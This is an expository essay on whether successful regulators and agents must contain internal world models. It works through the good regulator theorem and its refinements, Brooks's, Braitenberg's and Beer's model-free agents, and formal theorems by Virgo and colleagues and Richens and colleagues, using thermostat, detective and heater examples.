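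The clock is much more like a model than the doorstop is. As *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle* points out, the good regulator theorem treats the environment as a fresh random draw each time, while this controller also follows how the environment changes. But the result comes mostly from the assumptions. When a reader of *The Internal Model Principle* asked whether it simply assumed its conclusion, Harwood said that this sounded about right. In Harwood's view, Wonham adds the claim that real controllers naturally satisfy the assumptions when they are doing their job. An ordinary thermostat doesn't satisfy them, because whether it will switch off in the next minute depends on how warm the room is, and not just on whether it is on now. Thobani thinks that the principle's definition of an internal model is also too permissive.

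### Regulators with incomplete information

Wentworth tried to repair the good regulator theorem. He gives the regulator an observation X, which may reveal only part of the system's state S. He also changes the regulator's goal from low entropy to high expected utility, so it has to aim for good outcomes and not just predictable ones.

Such a regulator only needs to take account of the posterior, P(S | X), which is the probability of each possible state given the observation. If two observations lead to the same posterior, every action has the same expected utility after either of them, so responding to them differently would add unnecessary complexity. The simplest optimal regulator's action is therefore a function of the posterior. The regulator behaves as though it calculated P(S | X), discarded the observation and then chose an action, but it need not carry out these steps.

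Wentworth wasn't sure whether this also holds for a regulator that minimises entropy. A regulator that maximises expected utility can deal with each observation separately, because expected utilities add up in a way that entropies don't. For example, if a controller keeps the room at exactly 18 degrees after one observation and at exactly 22 after another, the entropy of the temperature is zero in each case, but if the observations are equally likely, the overall entropy is 1 bit. The best response to one observation therefore depends on how the regulator responds to the others.

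Harwood proved in 2025 that the result holds anyway. Suppose that after some observation a regulator takes action a with probability q and action b otherwise. We keep its responses to all other observations fixed. Let P_a be the overall distribution of outcomes if it always took a after this observation, and P_b the distribution if it always took b. The actual distribution is a mixture of the two, and the entropy of a mixture is never lower than the weighted average of the entropies:

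$$H\bigl(qP_a+(1-q)P_b\bigr)\;\ge\;q\,H(P_a)+(1-q)\,H(P_b)$$

If P_a and P_b differ and the regulator mixes the two actions, the left side is strictly greater, so either always taking a or always taking b must give a lower entropy than mixing them. Choosing at random can be optimal only if both actions lead to the same distribution, and even then it does not lower the entropy.

Responding differently to two observations with the same posterior is like choosing at random, because the difference between the observations carries no information about the system. The argument against random choice therefore also applies here. Harwood's version also allows chance to affect the outcome after the regulator has acted, and it drops Conant and Ashby's simplifying assumption that all optimal regulators lead to the same distribution of outcomes. This version is more general than the original theorem,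 but he stresses that it is still only about behaviour.

### When a regulator has to store the posterior

Wentworth's main result does concern the inside of a regulator. In this version, the regulator first receives X and stores some information about it, which Wentworth calls M. Later it receives Y, which determines its task, and it must then act using only M and Y.

Suppose an electrician may have swapped the wires in the heated room. During the night, the controller tests the heater with an unreliable sensor and gets one of four results. In the morning it has to warm the room, and all it has from the test is what it stored. It needs to send "on" if the wires are normal and "off" if they are swapped. It scores 1 if the room gets warm and 0 if it doesn't. On some mornings it can instead use a portable heater, which always works but is weaker and scores 0.75. The controller learns from Y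 whether the portable heater is available.

| Test result | Probability that the wires are swapped | Best choice without portable heater | Best choice with portable heater | Value to store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | "on" | "on" | 1 |
| B | 0.1 | "on" | "on" | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | "on" | Portable heater | 2 |
| D | 0.7 | "off" | Portable heater | 3 |

After result C, for example, "on" has an expected score of 0.6 and "off" has 0.4, so the portable heater is better than either. If it isn't available, "on" is the best choice.

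The controller must distinguish C from D, because it needs to send different signals after them on mornings without the portable heater. It must also distinguish C from A and B, because the best choices differ when the portable heater is available. But on any given morning the best choice is the same after A as after B, so storing the difference between them would waste memory. The optimal controller that uses the least memory therefore stores one of three values, each corresponding to one probability that the wires are swapped.

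Wentworth's general proof has the same form. If two observations give the same posterior, the same actions are best in every task, and a regulator that stores as little as possible won't distinguish them. If they give different posteriors, then by assumption there is a task for which the best actions differ, so the regulator has to distinguish them. Together, these give

$$M(x)=M(x')\quad\text{if and only if}\quad P(S\mid x)=P(S\mid x')$$

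M is therefore the posterior in an arbitrary code. For example, the controller could label the three probabilities 7, 12 and 40. For simplicity, Wentworth assumes that there is only one optimal way to behave, but he thinks the conclusion would hold without this assumption.

This is a much better reason than Conant and Ashby's for saying that a regulator contains a model. M is a physical part of the controller, it carries information about something the controller can't observe at the time, and the controller's choice depends on it. M comes close to meeting Thobani's requirements, although it's debatable whether a stored label makes a prediction or merely stands for one.

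### What happens without each condition

The result requires the regulator to act optimally, keep information from an earlier time, be penalized for storing it, and be ready for a sufficiently varied set of tasks. Removing each of these four conditions from the example shows what it contributes.

The theorem requires an optimal controller, but a controller can score nearly as well while storing less. Suppose that the four test results are equally likely and that the portable heater is available on half of all mornings. An optimal controller has an average score of 0.80. A simpler controller could store just two values, one for A, B or C and one for D. It would make the wrong choice only after C on mornings with the portable heater, and its average would be about 0.78. That is almost 98 per cent of the best possible score, without storing the posterior. Real agents are rarely optimal, so the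 theorem can't guarantee that they store exactly what the optimal one does.

The controller needs a memory only because it runs the test before it learns what the task is. If it could run the test afterwards, it could apply a fixed rule to the result, and we could conclude only that it behaves as though it had calculated the posterior. A thermostat can measure the temperature whenever it needs to, so Wentworth's theorem doesn't imply that it contains a model.

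If using memory carried no penalty, the controller could store the test result itself, even though distinguishing A from B would bring no benefit. Anyone who knew how the sensor worked could still calculate the posterior from the stored result. But the memory would be a log of observations, and might contain much that is unrelated to the system's state.

This condition also makes it hard to apply the theorem to neural networks. One of Wentworth's readers concluded that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build, remember and use internal models of their environments. The theorem's variables have natural counterparts here: X is the training data, M is the network's weights and Y is a new input. After training, the network no longer has access to the data and must handle many different inputs. But ordinary training doesn't reach an optimum or minimize the information in the weights,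 and language models can often recite passages from their training text. The theorem gives a reason to expect the weights to contain information about the world, but it doesn't prove that a particular network stores a posterior.

The variety of tasks determines how much detail the regulator has to store. If the portable heater were never available, the controller would need to know only whether the probability of swapped wires was above one half, so two values would be enough. Even with both tasks, it wouldn't need to distinguish a probability of 0.10 from one of 0.15, since "on" is the best choice in either case. Adding mornings with a better portable heater that scores 0.87 would make the distinction necessary, because that heater is worth using at 0.15 but not at 0.10. The doorstop has only one task, and the same action is always best, so it doesn't need to store anything.

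Success in a wide range of environments, as Legg and Hutter describe it, is therefore more closely tied to models than success at a single task is. An agent that can excel at one task by following a fixed rule may have to store much more information if it doesn't know which task it will face next.

But even a controller that satisfies all four conditions doesn't have to store everything we would want from a world model. The value in its memory represents how likely it is that the wires are swapped, but not what "on" does when they are swapped or how quickly the room warms up. The designer may have used such facts to work out the best choices, but in the morning the finished controller needs only a lookup table with six entries, one for each combination of a stored value and a task.

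## Behaviour without a stored model, and models an observer attributes

An agent that can look again whenever it needs to has little reason to store what it has seen. The roboticist Rodney Brooks designed robots on this principle, and in his 1991 paper *Intelligence without representation* he argued that most intelligent behaviour needs no internal model of the world.

### Brooks's layered robots

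Many robots of the time used one program to turn camera images into a description of the world and another to plan with that description. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, a reply to Brooks, Kirsh (1991) explains that Brooks objected to this approach because researchers had not studied what the senses need to deliver for a given task. Brooks thought they had assumed that vision somehow produces a tidy formal model, and then worked on planning and learning inside that model.

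Brooks instead assumed that behaviour divides into activities, such as avoiding obstacles or collecting cans, each with its own needs for sensing and control. A designer can therefore give each activity its own connection from sensors to motors and run all the activities at once. He also assumed that activities can be ordered by complexity, so a designer can get the simplest working reliably before adding others on top. One of his first robots had three layers. The lowest moved it away from anything that came too close. The next made it wander in random directions while the lowest prevented collisions. The third made it look for distant places and head towards them.

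The layers consist of small finite state machines. According to Kirsh, each reads only 10 or 20 bits at a time. Some wires carry signals that replace another machine's input or block its output, which lets one activity take priority over another. Kirsh imagines an insect-like robot that feeds on sugar and must escape slow predators. It has separate circuits for feeding, wandering, running away and stopping short. When something looms in front of it, the signal to stop overrides the rest. The robot seems to choose between several goals, but it never predicts the results of any action.

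This works only if the robot's surroundings contain enough information to guide it, which is Brooks's next premise. Kirsh illustrates it with a jigsaw puzzle. The player doesn't have to think ahead, because a correctly placed piece never prevents another from fitting later. If she can't tell which of five pieces belongs in a gap, she can try one and, if it doesn't fit, see from the mismatch which detail of the shape matters.

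Brooks adds that an agent needs only a small part of this information. In a building where every door has right angles, a robot might recognise doors by two opposite corners. A robot that collects cola cans might start moving its hand when the view in front of it stops moving and contains a streak of red. One of Brooks's robots, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from desks in his laboratory.

The remaining premise is that the hard part of intelligent action is deciding which activity should be in control, and that fixed priorities and the present situation are usually enough to determine this. If all the premises are true of most of what people do, then most of it needs no model. Kirsh reports that Brooks puts the share at 97 per cent.

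Brooks also argued from evolution, which took about three billion years to get from single cells to the first insects but less than half a billion to get from there to humans. He inferred that perception and movement are the difficult part and that reasoning is fairly simple once they are in place. But the time evolution took is weak evidence of difficulty, since reasoning may have appeared late for other reasons. The robots are better evidence, but only for activities like the ones they performed. Kirsh doubts that we can learn much about higher abilities from success at wandering, avoiding obstacles and following corridors.

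It's also unclear how much representation Brooks meant to rule out. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes a later paper in which he rejects the criticism that he allowed none. He ruled out explicit representations of goals and traditional objective models, in which a robot identifies and tracks every object, but he accepted "partial models of the world". Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, argues that Brooks's robots are distinguished by their lack of central control, and that they contain as much or as little representation as traditional systems.

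Kirsh similarly points out that many of the wires inside the robots carry signals that vary with something outside, such as the edge of an object. If that is enough for representation, the robots contain many representations. But a signal that means "something is close" doesn't let anyone predict what will happen next, so it isn't a world model.

### Braitenberg's vehicles

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described even simpler machines in his book *Vehicles*. One has a wheel on each side, each with its own motor, and two light sensors at the front. The more light a sensor receives, the faster it drives the motor connected to it.

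Suppose a lamp is ahead and to the left, so the left sensor reads 3 and the right reads 2. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, the left wheel turns faster. The vehicle veers right, away from the lamp, and slows down as it reaches darker places. Braitenberg called this behaviour fear. If the wires cross, the right wheel turns faster, and the vehicle veers towards the lamp and speeds up until it hits it. He called this aggression. In another version, the wires don't cross and light slows the motors down. That vehicle turns towards the lamp and comes to rest in front of it, which he called love.

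None of these vehicles stores the lamp's position. They respond only to the light currently reaching their sensors, so if someone moves the lamp, they respond to its new position at once. But if someone switches it off, their later movements no longer depend on where the lamp was. Like the thermostat, a vehicle also cannot detect that someone has swapped its wires.

### Beer's evolved agent

An agent that makes distinctions and has a changing internal state is a harder case for people who believe in internal models. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, Beer studied a simulated agent that moves left and right to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. The agent and the circles are both 30 units across. The diamonds have sides of 30 units and are about 42 units wide.

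The agent senses objects along seven rays, each of which gives a stronger signal when the object is closer. The signals go to seven sensory neurons, which connect to five further neurons and then to two that control movement. A genetic algorithm varied the strengths of the connections and other properties of the neurons, and kept the networks that finished closest to circles and farthest from diamonds. Nobody programmed a method for telling the two shapes apart. Seven of 14 such experiments produced an agent that scored above 90 per cent. The best agent averaged 99.83 per cent on the 24 starting positions used during evolution and 97.08 per cent on 10,000 random ones.

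This agent first moves until the object is in the middle of its view, then scans back and forth across it. If the object is a circle, the scans get smaller until the agent is directly underneath. If it is a diamond, the agent eventually makes a large movement away. Beer tested which features mattered by removing corners from the diamond. A single corner on the left or right was enough to make the agent avoid the object, while the corner pointing down made little difference. The agent responded mainly to width, and the boundary between catching and avoiding was at about 33 units.

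Beer then looked for this distinction inside the network. He found no circle detectors or corner detectors, and no combination of neurons that seemed to represent width. He also swapped the object for the other shape at various moments during its fall. The agent seemed committed to catching a circle at some moments and uncommitted again at later ones, so it didn't decide at any single point. When he held objects still at a very short distance, the agent avoided circles and moved underneath diamonds, the opposite of its task. This never happens in normal trials, because by then the agent has already caught or avoided the object. Beer concluded that the network alone doesn't "know" the difference between the shapes, and that the distinction arises only when the network, the body and a falling object interact.

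This is good evidence that an agent can sort objects into categories without an internal label for each. The network may still contain information about the object, since its state depends on what it has sensed. Beer would reply that counting this information as a representation sets the standard too low. He argues that if "representation" means any internal state correlated with something outside, the claim that minds use representations is no longer substantial.

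### Tasks that depend on what is absent

The standard objection is that all these agents can sense what they are dealing with. Kirsh lists human activities for which present perception isn't enough: predicting what others will do, taking precautions against future dangers, following advice given from another point of view, working out how much paper is needed to wrap a parcel, and making things up. Even when making tea, where pouring and stirring may need only perception, someone has to work out how many cups to bring and arrange them so that the tray stays stable on the way to the parlour.

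Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, made the objection famous. Facchin explains in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* that they call a problem "representation-hungry" if it concerns something absent or abstract. To illustrate absence, they describe a macaque that avoids fighting another after seeing it groom a high-ranking female, who may support the groomer in a fight. The macaque keeps avoiding this opponent long after the grooming ends, so it seems to have stored something about what it saw. Something is abstract if it has no single physical sign. The pope's possessions, for instance, share no appearance by which a robot could recognise them all. Clark and Toribio claim only that the robots and simulated insects of the time hadn't provided a model-free explanation of such abilities, not that one is impossible.

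Beer answers that dealing with absent things requires only internal state. An agent with internal state can respond to the same input differently depending on its past, and can prepare for something that hasn't happened yet. He adds that every physical system has internal state, and that few people would call all of it representation. He concedes that the objection has some truth when applied to his own experiment, because the falling object is always in view.

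Degenaar and Myin, in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, argue that an object's absence makes no difference to whether an agent needs to represent it. They imagine a woman who has walked around a sideboard in her hallway for years. One day someone removes it, and in the dark she takes the same curved path as before. If she didn't need to represent the sideboard while it was there, it would be strange if she needed to once it was gone. Unlike the macaque's caution, though, her path is a mistake. It is harder to explain how an agent can act successfully on something it can't sense. Degenaar and Myin partly answer this by discussing imagination, which is normally about absent things. They suggest that to imagine an object is to go through some of the motions of looking at it, since people's eyes make similar movements in both cases. If seeing needs no representations, which this argument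 doesn't establish, imagining may not need them either.

Facchin argues that the information agents need is generally available in their surroundings. He therefore rejects an assumption behind the objection, that this information is usually missing and so agents have to store it.

Clark's commentary on Beer's experiment, *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, raises a different problem. A child playing the same game would sometimes move the wrong way and immediately know she had made a mistake. Beer's agent can't recognise its mistakes like this, because its movements are its only judgements. Clark suspects that a system that really knows the difference between circles and diamonds would have internal states that stand for each. This is a prediction about more capable agents, so one small evolved network can't refute it.

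Suppose people arrive at six o'clock every day and the room takes an hour to heat. A thermostat that someone switches on at six will warm the room too late. A timer that uses its internal state to track the time can start the heater at five and have the room warm by six, although it stores nothing about how rooms warm up. Beer is therefore right that an agent can prepare for the future without predicting it. But the timer works because someone else worked out that heating the room takes an hour. If the guests say they are coming at four tomorrow and the night is unusually cold, the timer will start the heater too late, while a planner with a model of how quickly the room warms can change the start time.

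Kirsh similarly argues that finite state machines can cope when the future depends on the present in a simple way, but not when it branches in many directions. The number of different absent things an agent has to deal with therefore seems to matter more than whether anything is absent. A later reply to Brooks, a theorem about agents that can achieve many long goals, makes a similar idea precise.

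### The good set and the regulating set

Brooks also wrote that representations appear "only in the eye or mind of the observer". The lecture notes *Brooks: Intelligence without Representation* compare this view to Dennett's intentional stance. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) formalise a similar idea in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They accept that agents like Braitenberg's and Beer's seem to have no model, but prove that an observer can attribute one to any agent that regulates successfully. Their proof does not need Conant and Ashby's condition that the regulator be as simple as possible.

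In their setup, time passes in steps and nothing happens by chance. The agent has a set X of internal states and two rules. The rule r gives its action in each state, and the rule u gives its next state, based on its present state and what it senses. The environment has a set Y of states and one rule, e, which takes its present state and the agent's action and gives its next state and the agent's next sensor reading. On each step the agent acts, the environment changes, and the agent receives a reading and changes its state. If they start in states x and y, they end the step in

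$$\bigl(u(x,s),\,y'\bigr),\quad\text{where}\quad (y',s)=e\bigl(y,r(x)\bigr)$$

Here s is the sensor reading and y′ is the environment's new state.

The observer defines success by choosing a good set G, which contains every acceptable pair of an agent state and an environment state. The goal can concern the environment, as when a thermostat must keep a room between 19 and 25 °C, or the agent itself, as when an animal must keep its body warm.

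A regulating set R is a non-empty set of pairs that lies entirely within G and that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. Virgo and colleagues call the agent a good regulator if such a set exists. This is a weak requirement, because the agent only has to succeed from at least one starting point. Beer's agent, for example, fails if a diamond starts exactly above its centre, because the symmetry means nothing makes it move to one side, but we can leave that starting point out of R.

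### How the observer assigns beliefs

Suppose an observer knows R and can see only the agent's internal state, x. Assuming that the pair is in R, she can work out which states the environment might be in. She attributes this set to the agent as its belief:

$$\psi(x)=\{\,y\in Y:(x,y)\in R\,\}$$

The set ψ(x) contains all the environment states that the agent "believes" possible when it is in state x. The agent is certain if the set contains only one environment state, and completely uncertain if it contains all of Y. An internal state that doesn't occur in R gets an empty set, which Virgo and colleagues call an absurd belief, but the agent never enters such a state if it starts in R.

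Beliefs should also change sensibly with new evidence. Imagine someone who knows how the environment works and that it is in one of the states in a set B. She takes an action a and gets the reading s. She can then work out where each state in B would have led, and keep only those results that would have produced s:

$$\mathrm{update}(B,a,s)=\{\,y':(y',s)=e(y,a)\text{ for some }y\in B\,\}$$

Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget some of what it has learned, so its new belief may include further states, but it must include every state that is still possible. The beliefs attributed to the agent are consistent if they always meet this standard.

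The beliefs given by ψ do meet it, because the agent and environment can't leave R. If the agent in state x believes that environment state y is possible, then the pair (x, y) is in R. After one step, the agent is in state u(x, s) and the environment is in y′, and this new pair must also be in R. So y′ is among the states that the agent now believes possible. This holds for every y in the old belief, so the new belief contains every state it should.

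### The theorem

The observer can describe the agent's goal in the same way. For each internal state x, let φ(x) be the set of environment states that are acceptable in combination with x, meaning that the pair is in G. The theorem states that an agent is a good regulator, with good set G and regulating set R, if and only if three things are true of its attributed beliefs and goals:

- Its beliefs update consistently.
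- In at least one internal state, it believes something other than the absurd empty set.
- In every internal state, it believes only in environment states that satisfy its goal, so ψ(x) is contained in φ(x).

In the proof, these conditions correspond to the three parts of the definition of a regulating set. Consistent beliefs correspond to a set that the pair can't leave, and the argument above works in both directions. The second condition holds exactly when R contains at least one pair, and the third holds exactly when every pair in R is also in G.

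The beliefs are always about the environment, even if the goal concerns only the agent's own state. Virgo and colleagues therefore conclude, informally, that any system that regulates itself well can be interpreted as having a model of its surroundings. They prove the theorem only for deterministic systems and say it isn't obvious how to extend it to random ones.

### A thermostat between 19 and 25 degrees

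We can work out these beliefs for a simple thermostat. Suppose the temperature is always a whole number of degrees. It rises by one degree a minute with the heater on and falls by one with the heater off. The thermostat has two internal states, "on" and "off". Each minute, its sensor detects only whether the room is below 22 degrees. If it is, the thermostat enters the "on" state. Otherwise, it enters the "off" state. The good set contains every pair with a temperature from 19 to 25.

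The largest regulating set combines "on" with temperatures from 19 to 24, and "off" with temperatures from 20 to 25. It leaves out "on" at 25 and "off" at 19, because the room would be outside the limits a minute later. The table shows how the attributed beliefs change.

| State and belief | Possible a minute later | Sensor reading | Still possible | New state and belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On, 19 to 24 | 20 to 25 | Below 22 | 20 or 21 | On, 19 to 24 |
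| On, 19 to 24 | 20 to 25 | 22 or above | 22 to 25 | Off, 20 to 25 |
| Off, 20 to 25 | 19 to 24 | Below 22 | 19 to 21 | On, 19 to 24 |
| Off, 20 to 25 | 19 to 24 | 22 or above | 22 to 24 | Off, 20 to 25 |

Every new belief includes all the temperatures that are still possible, so the beliefs are consistent, but they are also very vague. After the reading in the first row, a person could conclude that the room is at 20 or 21 degrees, but the thermostat goes back to "19 to 24" because it has no internal state for a narrower range.

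Another observer could choose a smaller regulating set. If the heater is on at 21 degrees, the room warms to 22 and the heater goes off. The room then cools to 21 and the heater comes on again. These two pairs of heater state and temperature form a regulating set by themselves. Using this set, the observer can describe the same thermostat as certain that the room is at 21 degrees when the heater is on and at 22 when it is off. Virgo and colleagues stress that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent, although the patterns that make them possible are real.

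The attributed model can also be wrong. Virgo and colleagues allow an observer to interpret an agent as having beliefs about an environment other than the one it is in. If an electrician swaps the wires, the observer can still interpret the thermostat as believing that "on" warms the room. The room cools, the sensor keeps reporting "below 22", and the thermostat keeps believing that the temperature is between 19 and 24. It retains too little information to detect the mistake, but a person with the same model who remembered everything would find a contradiction at the third such reading. She would have narrowed the temperature down to 20 or 21 after the first reading and to 21 after the second, so she would expect the room to have reached 22 by the third.

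### The doorstop and the detective

The doorstop has only one internal state, one action and one possible sensor reading. It succeeds as long as the door stays open, so it is a good regulator, and the theorem lets an observer attribute a belief to it. This belief is the set of all environment states from which the door will stay open. The set may be very complicated, covering many combinations of wind and pressure on the door, but it never changes. On each step, the attributed inference is that the environment was in this set before and so must still be in it now.

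Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective who looks for clues and talks to witnesses until she has identified the culprit. Suppose one of four suspects is guilty. The detective checks one alibi a day, always correctly, and has to name the culprit by the fourth day. Her internal state records whom she has cleared. At first, she believes that any of the four could be guilty. Once she has cleared the butler and the cook, she believes the culprit is one of the other two. Her beliefs depend on her internal state, and she needs that state to name the right person.

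Most of the apparent counterexamples are somewhere in between. If we divide time into short steps, we can attribute a belief to Beer's agent in each state of its neurons, about which objects might be above it and in which positions. When the agent would succeed only if the object were a circle, it "believes" that the object is a circle. This is compatible with Beer's failure to find a circle detector, because the belief belongs to the state of the whole network and depends on how the body and the object will move.

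### What a doorstop's model says about intelligence

One objection is that having a model can't be a sign of intelligence if even a doorstop has one. Virgo and colleagues respond that models can be more or less trivial. The doorstop's model is trivial because the beliefs attributed to the doorstop don't depend on its state, and the researchers see no need to take this interpretation seriously. They consider it an advantage that their theorem covers such cases, since any theorem of this kind has to account for both simple objects like doorstops and intelligent agents like detectives. They also reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that building a model is the only sensible way to design a regulator.

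This is a reasonable defence of the theorem, but it makes the question about intelligence depend on what counts as "trivial". Part of the problem is that the definition of a good regulator requires so little. A lazy detective who names the butler in every case without checking anything is a good regulator, because there is a regulating set for her, which contains the single pair in which she names the butler and the butler is guilty. The observer can therefore say that she is certain of the butler's guilt.

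The lazy detective no longer qualifies if the regulating set must include all four possible culprits at the start. A detective who names the butler meets her goal only if the butler is guilty, so the theorem implies that she believes he is. She began by believing that any of the four might be guilty, so her beliefs must have changed with the evidence. The doorstop can succeed in many kinds of weather without such a change, because the same action is right in all of them. An agent's model must be nontrivial if the agent has to succeed in situations that require different actions and that it can't tell apart at the start.

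Virgo and colleagues offer no measure of triviality, but they suggest that future work might compare interpretations numerically. A useful measure would have to consider both how many different beliefs an interpretation attributes to an agent and whether the agent's success depends on the differences between them. Counting alone would give the doorstop one belief, the thermostat two and the detective many more. But if the doorstop had a device that recorded the latest wind speed, an observer could attribute a different belief to it for each speed, even though the door would stay open just as well without the device.

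## Why agents that achieve many long goals must encode a model

Virgo and colleagues' observer has to know how the environment works before she can attribute beliefs to an agent. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove, conversely, that if an agent can achieve enough different goals, someone who knows only the possible states and actions can work out from the agent's choices how the environment behaves.

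### The environment, the goals and the agent

Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has a finite number of states, the agent always sees the current state, and it has at least two actions available. The transition function P_ss′(a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities never change and depend only on the current state and action. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake. This excludes environments like the "hell" in Leike and Hutter's proofs.

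Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation of the transition function with a known limit on its error. Suppose the heated room can be cold, warm or hot, and the heater is old. If the agent switches the heater on when the room is cold, the room will be warm a minute later with probability 0.3 and otherwise still cold. A world model of the room would contain an estimate of this probability and of every other transition probability.

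The simplest goal is to reach one of a set of states, or take one of a set of actions, either now, on the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these sub-goals, to be achieved in order. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also consist of alternative sequences, any one of which is enough. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine, which takes a series of steps that must all succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault. It should choose whichever is more likely to work.

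The agent is a policy that receives a goal along with the history and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. It need not be optimal. If ψ is a goal and δ is the failure rate, the requirement is

$$P(\psi\mid\pi)\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'}P(\psi\mid\pi')$$

If the best possible policy would achieve a goal with probability 0.6 and δ is 0.1, the agent must achieve it with probability at least 0.54. It must meet this standard for every goal up to depth n. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works or how it was trained.

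Their main theorem is that for any depth n greater than 1, the policy of such an agent determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

### How bets reveal a probability

The proof uses goals that work like bets. To estimate the 0.3 probability in the heated room, we have the agent try ten times to switch the heater on in the cold room. Before these tries, it sends "on" to bet that the room will become warm at most k times, or "off" to bet that it will become warm more than k times. This first signal doesn't count as a try. The agent achieves the goal if its bet is correct.

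Between tries, the agent has to return to the cold room. It can always do this eventually, and the goal has no time limit, so its chance of winning depends only on the bet and the heater. To prove that no route could improve this chance, Richens and colleagues imagine giving the agent an extra action that takes it straight back to the required state. Even then it could do no better, because the result of each try would still depend on chance.

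The number of successes therefore follows the binomial distribution, which describes repeated independent tries:

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | More than k |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than k |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More than k |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most k |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most k |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | At most k |

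As we increase k from zero, an optimal agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at k = 3. Dividing 3 by the ten tries gives an estimate of 0.3, which happens to be exactly right. We can tell which bet the agent has chosen from its first signal, so we don't have to watch it heat the room.

An agent with a failure rate above zero may switch slightly too early or too late. With δ = 0.1, it still has to switch at 3. With δ = 0.5, either bet is good enough at k = 2 and k = 3, because the worse bet is more than half as likely to succeed as the better one. The agent can therefore switch at 2, 3 or 4, which gives an estimate between 0.2 and 0.4. With 100 tries, the same agent has to switch between 28 and 32, so the estimate is between 0.28 and 0.32.

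Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole transition function. Each try adds two sub-goals, one for switching the heater on in the cold room and one for the result. The first signal adds one more, so a goal with 50 tries has a depth of 101.

### How accurate the model has to be

The table gives the largest possible error for several cases.

| Transition probability P | Failure rate δ | Depth 101 | Depth 10,001 |
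|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.0075 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.022 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.0015 |

Making the goals about a hundred times deeper reduces the limit to a tenth. Even a high failure rate allows an accurate estimate of P. With δ = 0.9, an agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, but if it meets this standard on goals of depth 10,001, its policy determines P to within about 0.02. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster than the limit does, roughly as δ/√n plus a term proportional to 1/n.

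The limit at depth 101 is larger than the rare transition's probability. Suppose that switching on the heater blows a fuse one time in a hundred. Over 50 tries, the chance that the fuse never blows is about 0.61, so "at most k" is the better bet for every k, including zero. The best bets would be the same if the fuse could never blow, so an agent could make them all correctly without encoding that it can blow. At least one blown fuse becomes more likely than none only at 69 tries, which takes a depth of 139. Rare transitions may be the ones that matter most for a real heater, but Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited depth or a failure rate above zero may not have to learn some of them.

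### Agents with only immediate goals

For goals of depth 1, the formula divides by zero, so the theorem doesn't establish whether agents with only such goals need a model. Richens and colleagues settle this with a second theorem about agents whose goals all have to be achieved on the very next step. Even if such an agent is optimal for every one of these goals, its policy doesn't rule out any value from 0 to 1 for any transition probability.

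The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal for an immediate goal, whatever the probabilities are. So knowing only that the agent's choices are optimal doesn't rule out any value of those probabilities.

The choices can still contain some information. If an agent that wants the room to be warm in a minute sends "on", then "on" is at least as likely to work as "off". But we can't tell whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.2 and 0.1, or equal. The second theorem shows only that an agent with immediate goals doesn't need a model to be optimal, so it may still have one.

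This suggests why a thermostat can do without a model, although neither theorem strictly applies to it, since the only goal it accepts is a set point. Turning the heater on when the room is too cold is the best rule whether the heater works 30 per cent of the time or 90 per cent, so we can't work out the heater's reliability from the rule. Even keeping a room at 20 degrees for ten years never requires the thermostat to choose between plans in advance, because in such a simple room the signal that is best for the next minute is also best for the years that follow. The bets are different because the agent must commit before it sees how any of the tries turn out.

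### Recovering models from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained agents on records of 500 to 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of experience. They used a simpler version of the bets to estimate the transition function from each agent's policy. The table gives the average error.

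| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 5,000 | 0.082 | 0.048 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

None of the agents met the theorem's requirement. Each failed completely at some goals that an optimal agent could have achieved, so its worst failure rate was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The method still recovered fairly accurate models. The average error also fell roughly as 1/√n, as in the theorem, if we take n to be the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate was at most 0.04.

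The estimates soon stopped improving as the goals got deeper, presumably because the recovered model was by then about as accurate as what the agent had learned. Errors were still large at depth 600 for agents with little experience.

The experiment is weaker evidence that capable agents in general encode models, because these agents were designed to build an explicit model from their experience and plan with it. The recovery method used only their policies, so the experiment does show that the method works without access to an agent's internals. It also shows that the method works when the assumptions fail, but not what it would recover from an agent that wasn't designed to use a model.

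### Agents that choose at random

The original proof requires an agent that never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption, but only for failure rates below one half. An agent that tosses a coin to choose each bet wins half the time, which is at least half as often as the best possible agent. It therefore achieves a failure rate of one half, even though its choices reveal nothing about the environment.

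Below one half, a good agent has to put more probability on the better bet whenever the difference between the two is large enough. We can then look for the value of k at which its preference changes. If N is the number of tries, so that the depth is 2N + 1, Cifuentes proves that

$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{N}}+\frac{2L}{3N}+\frac1N,\qquad L=\ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

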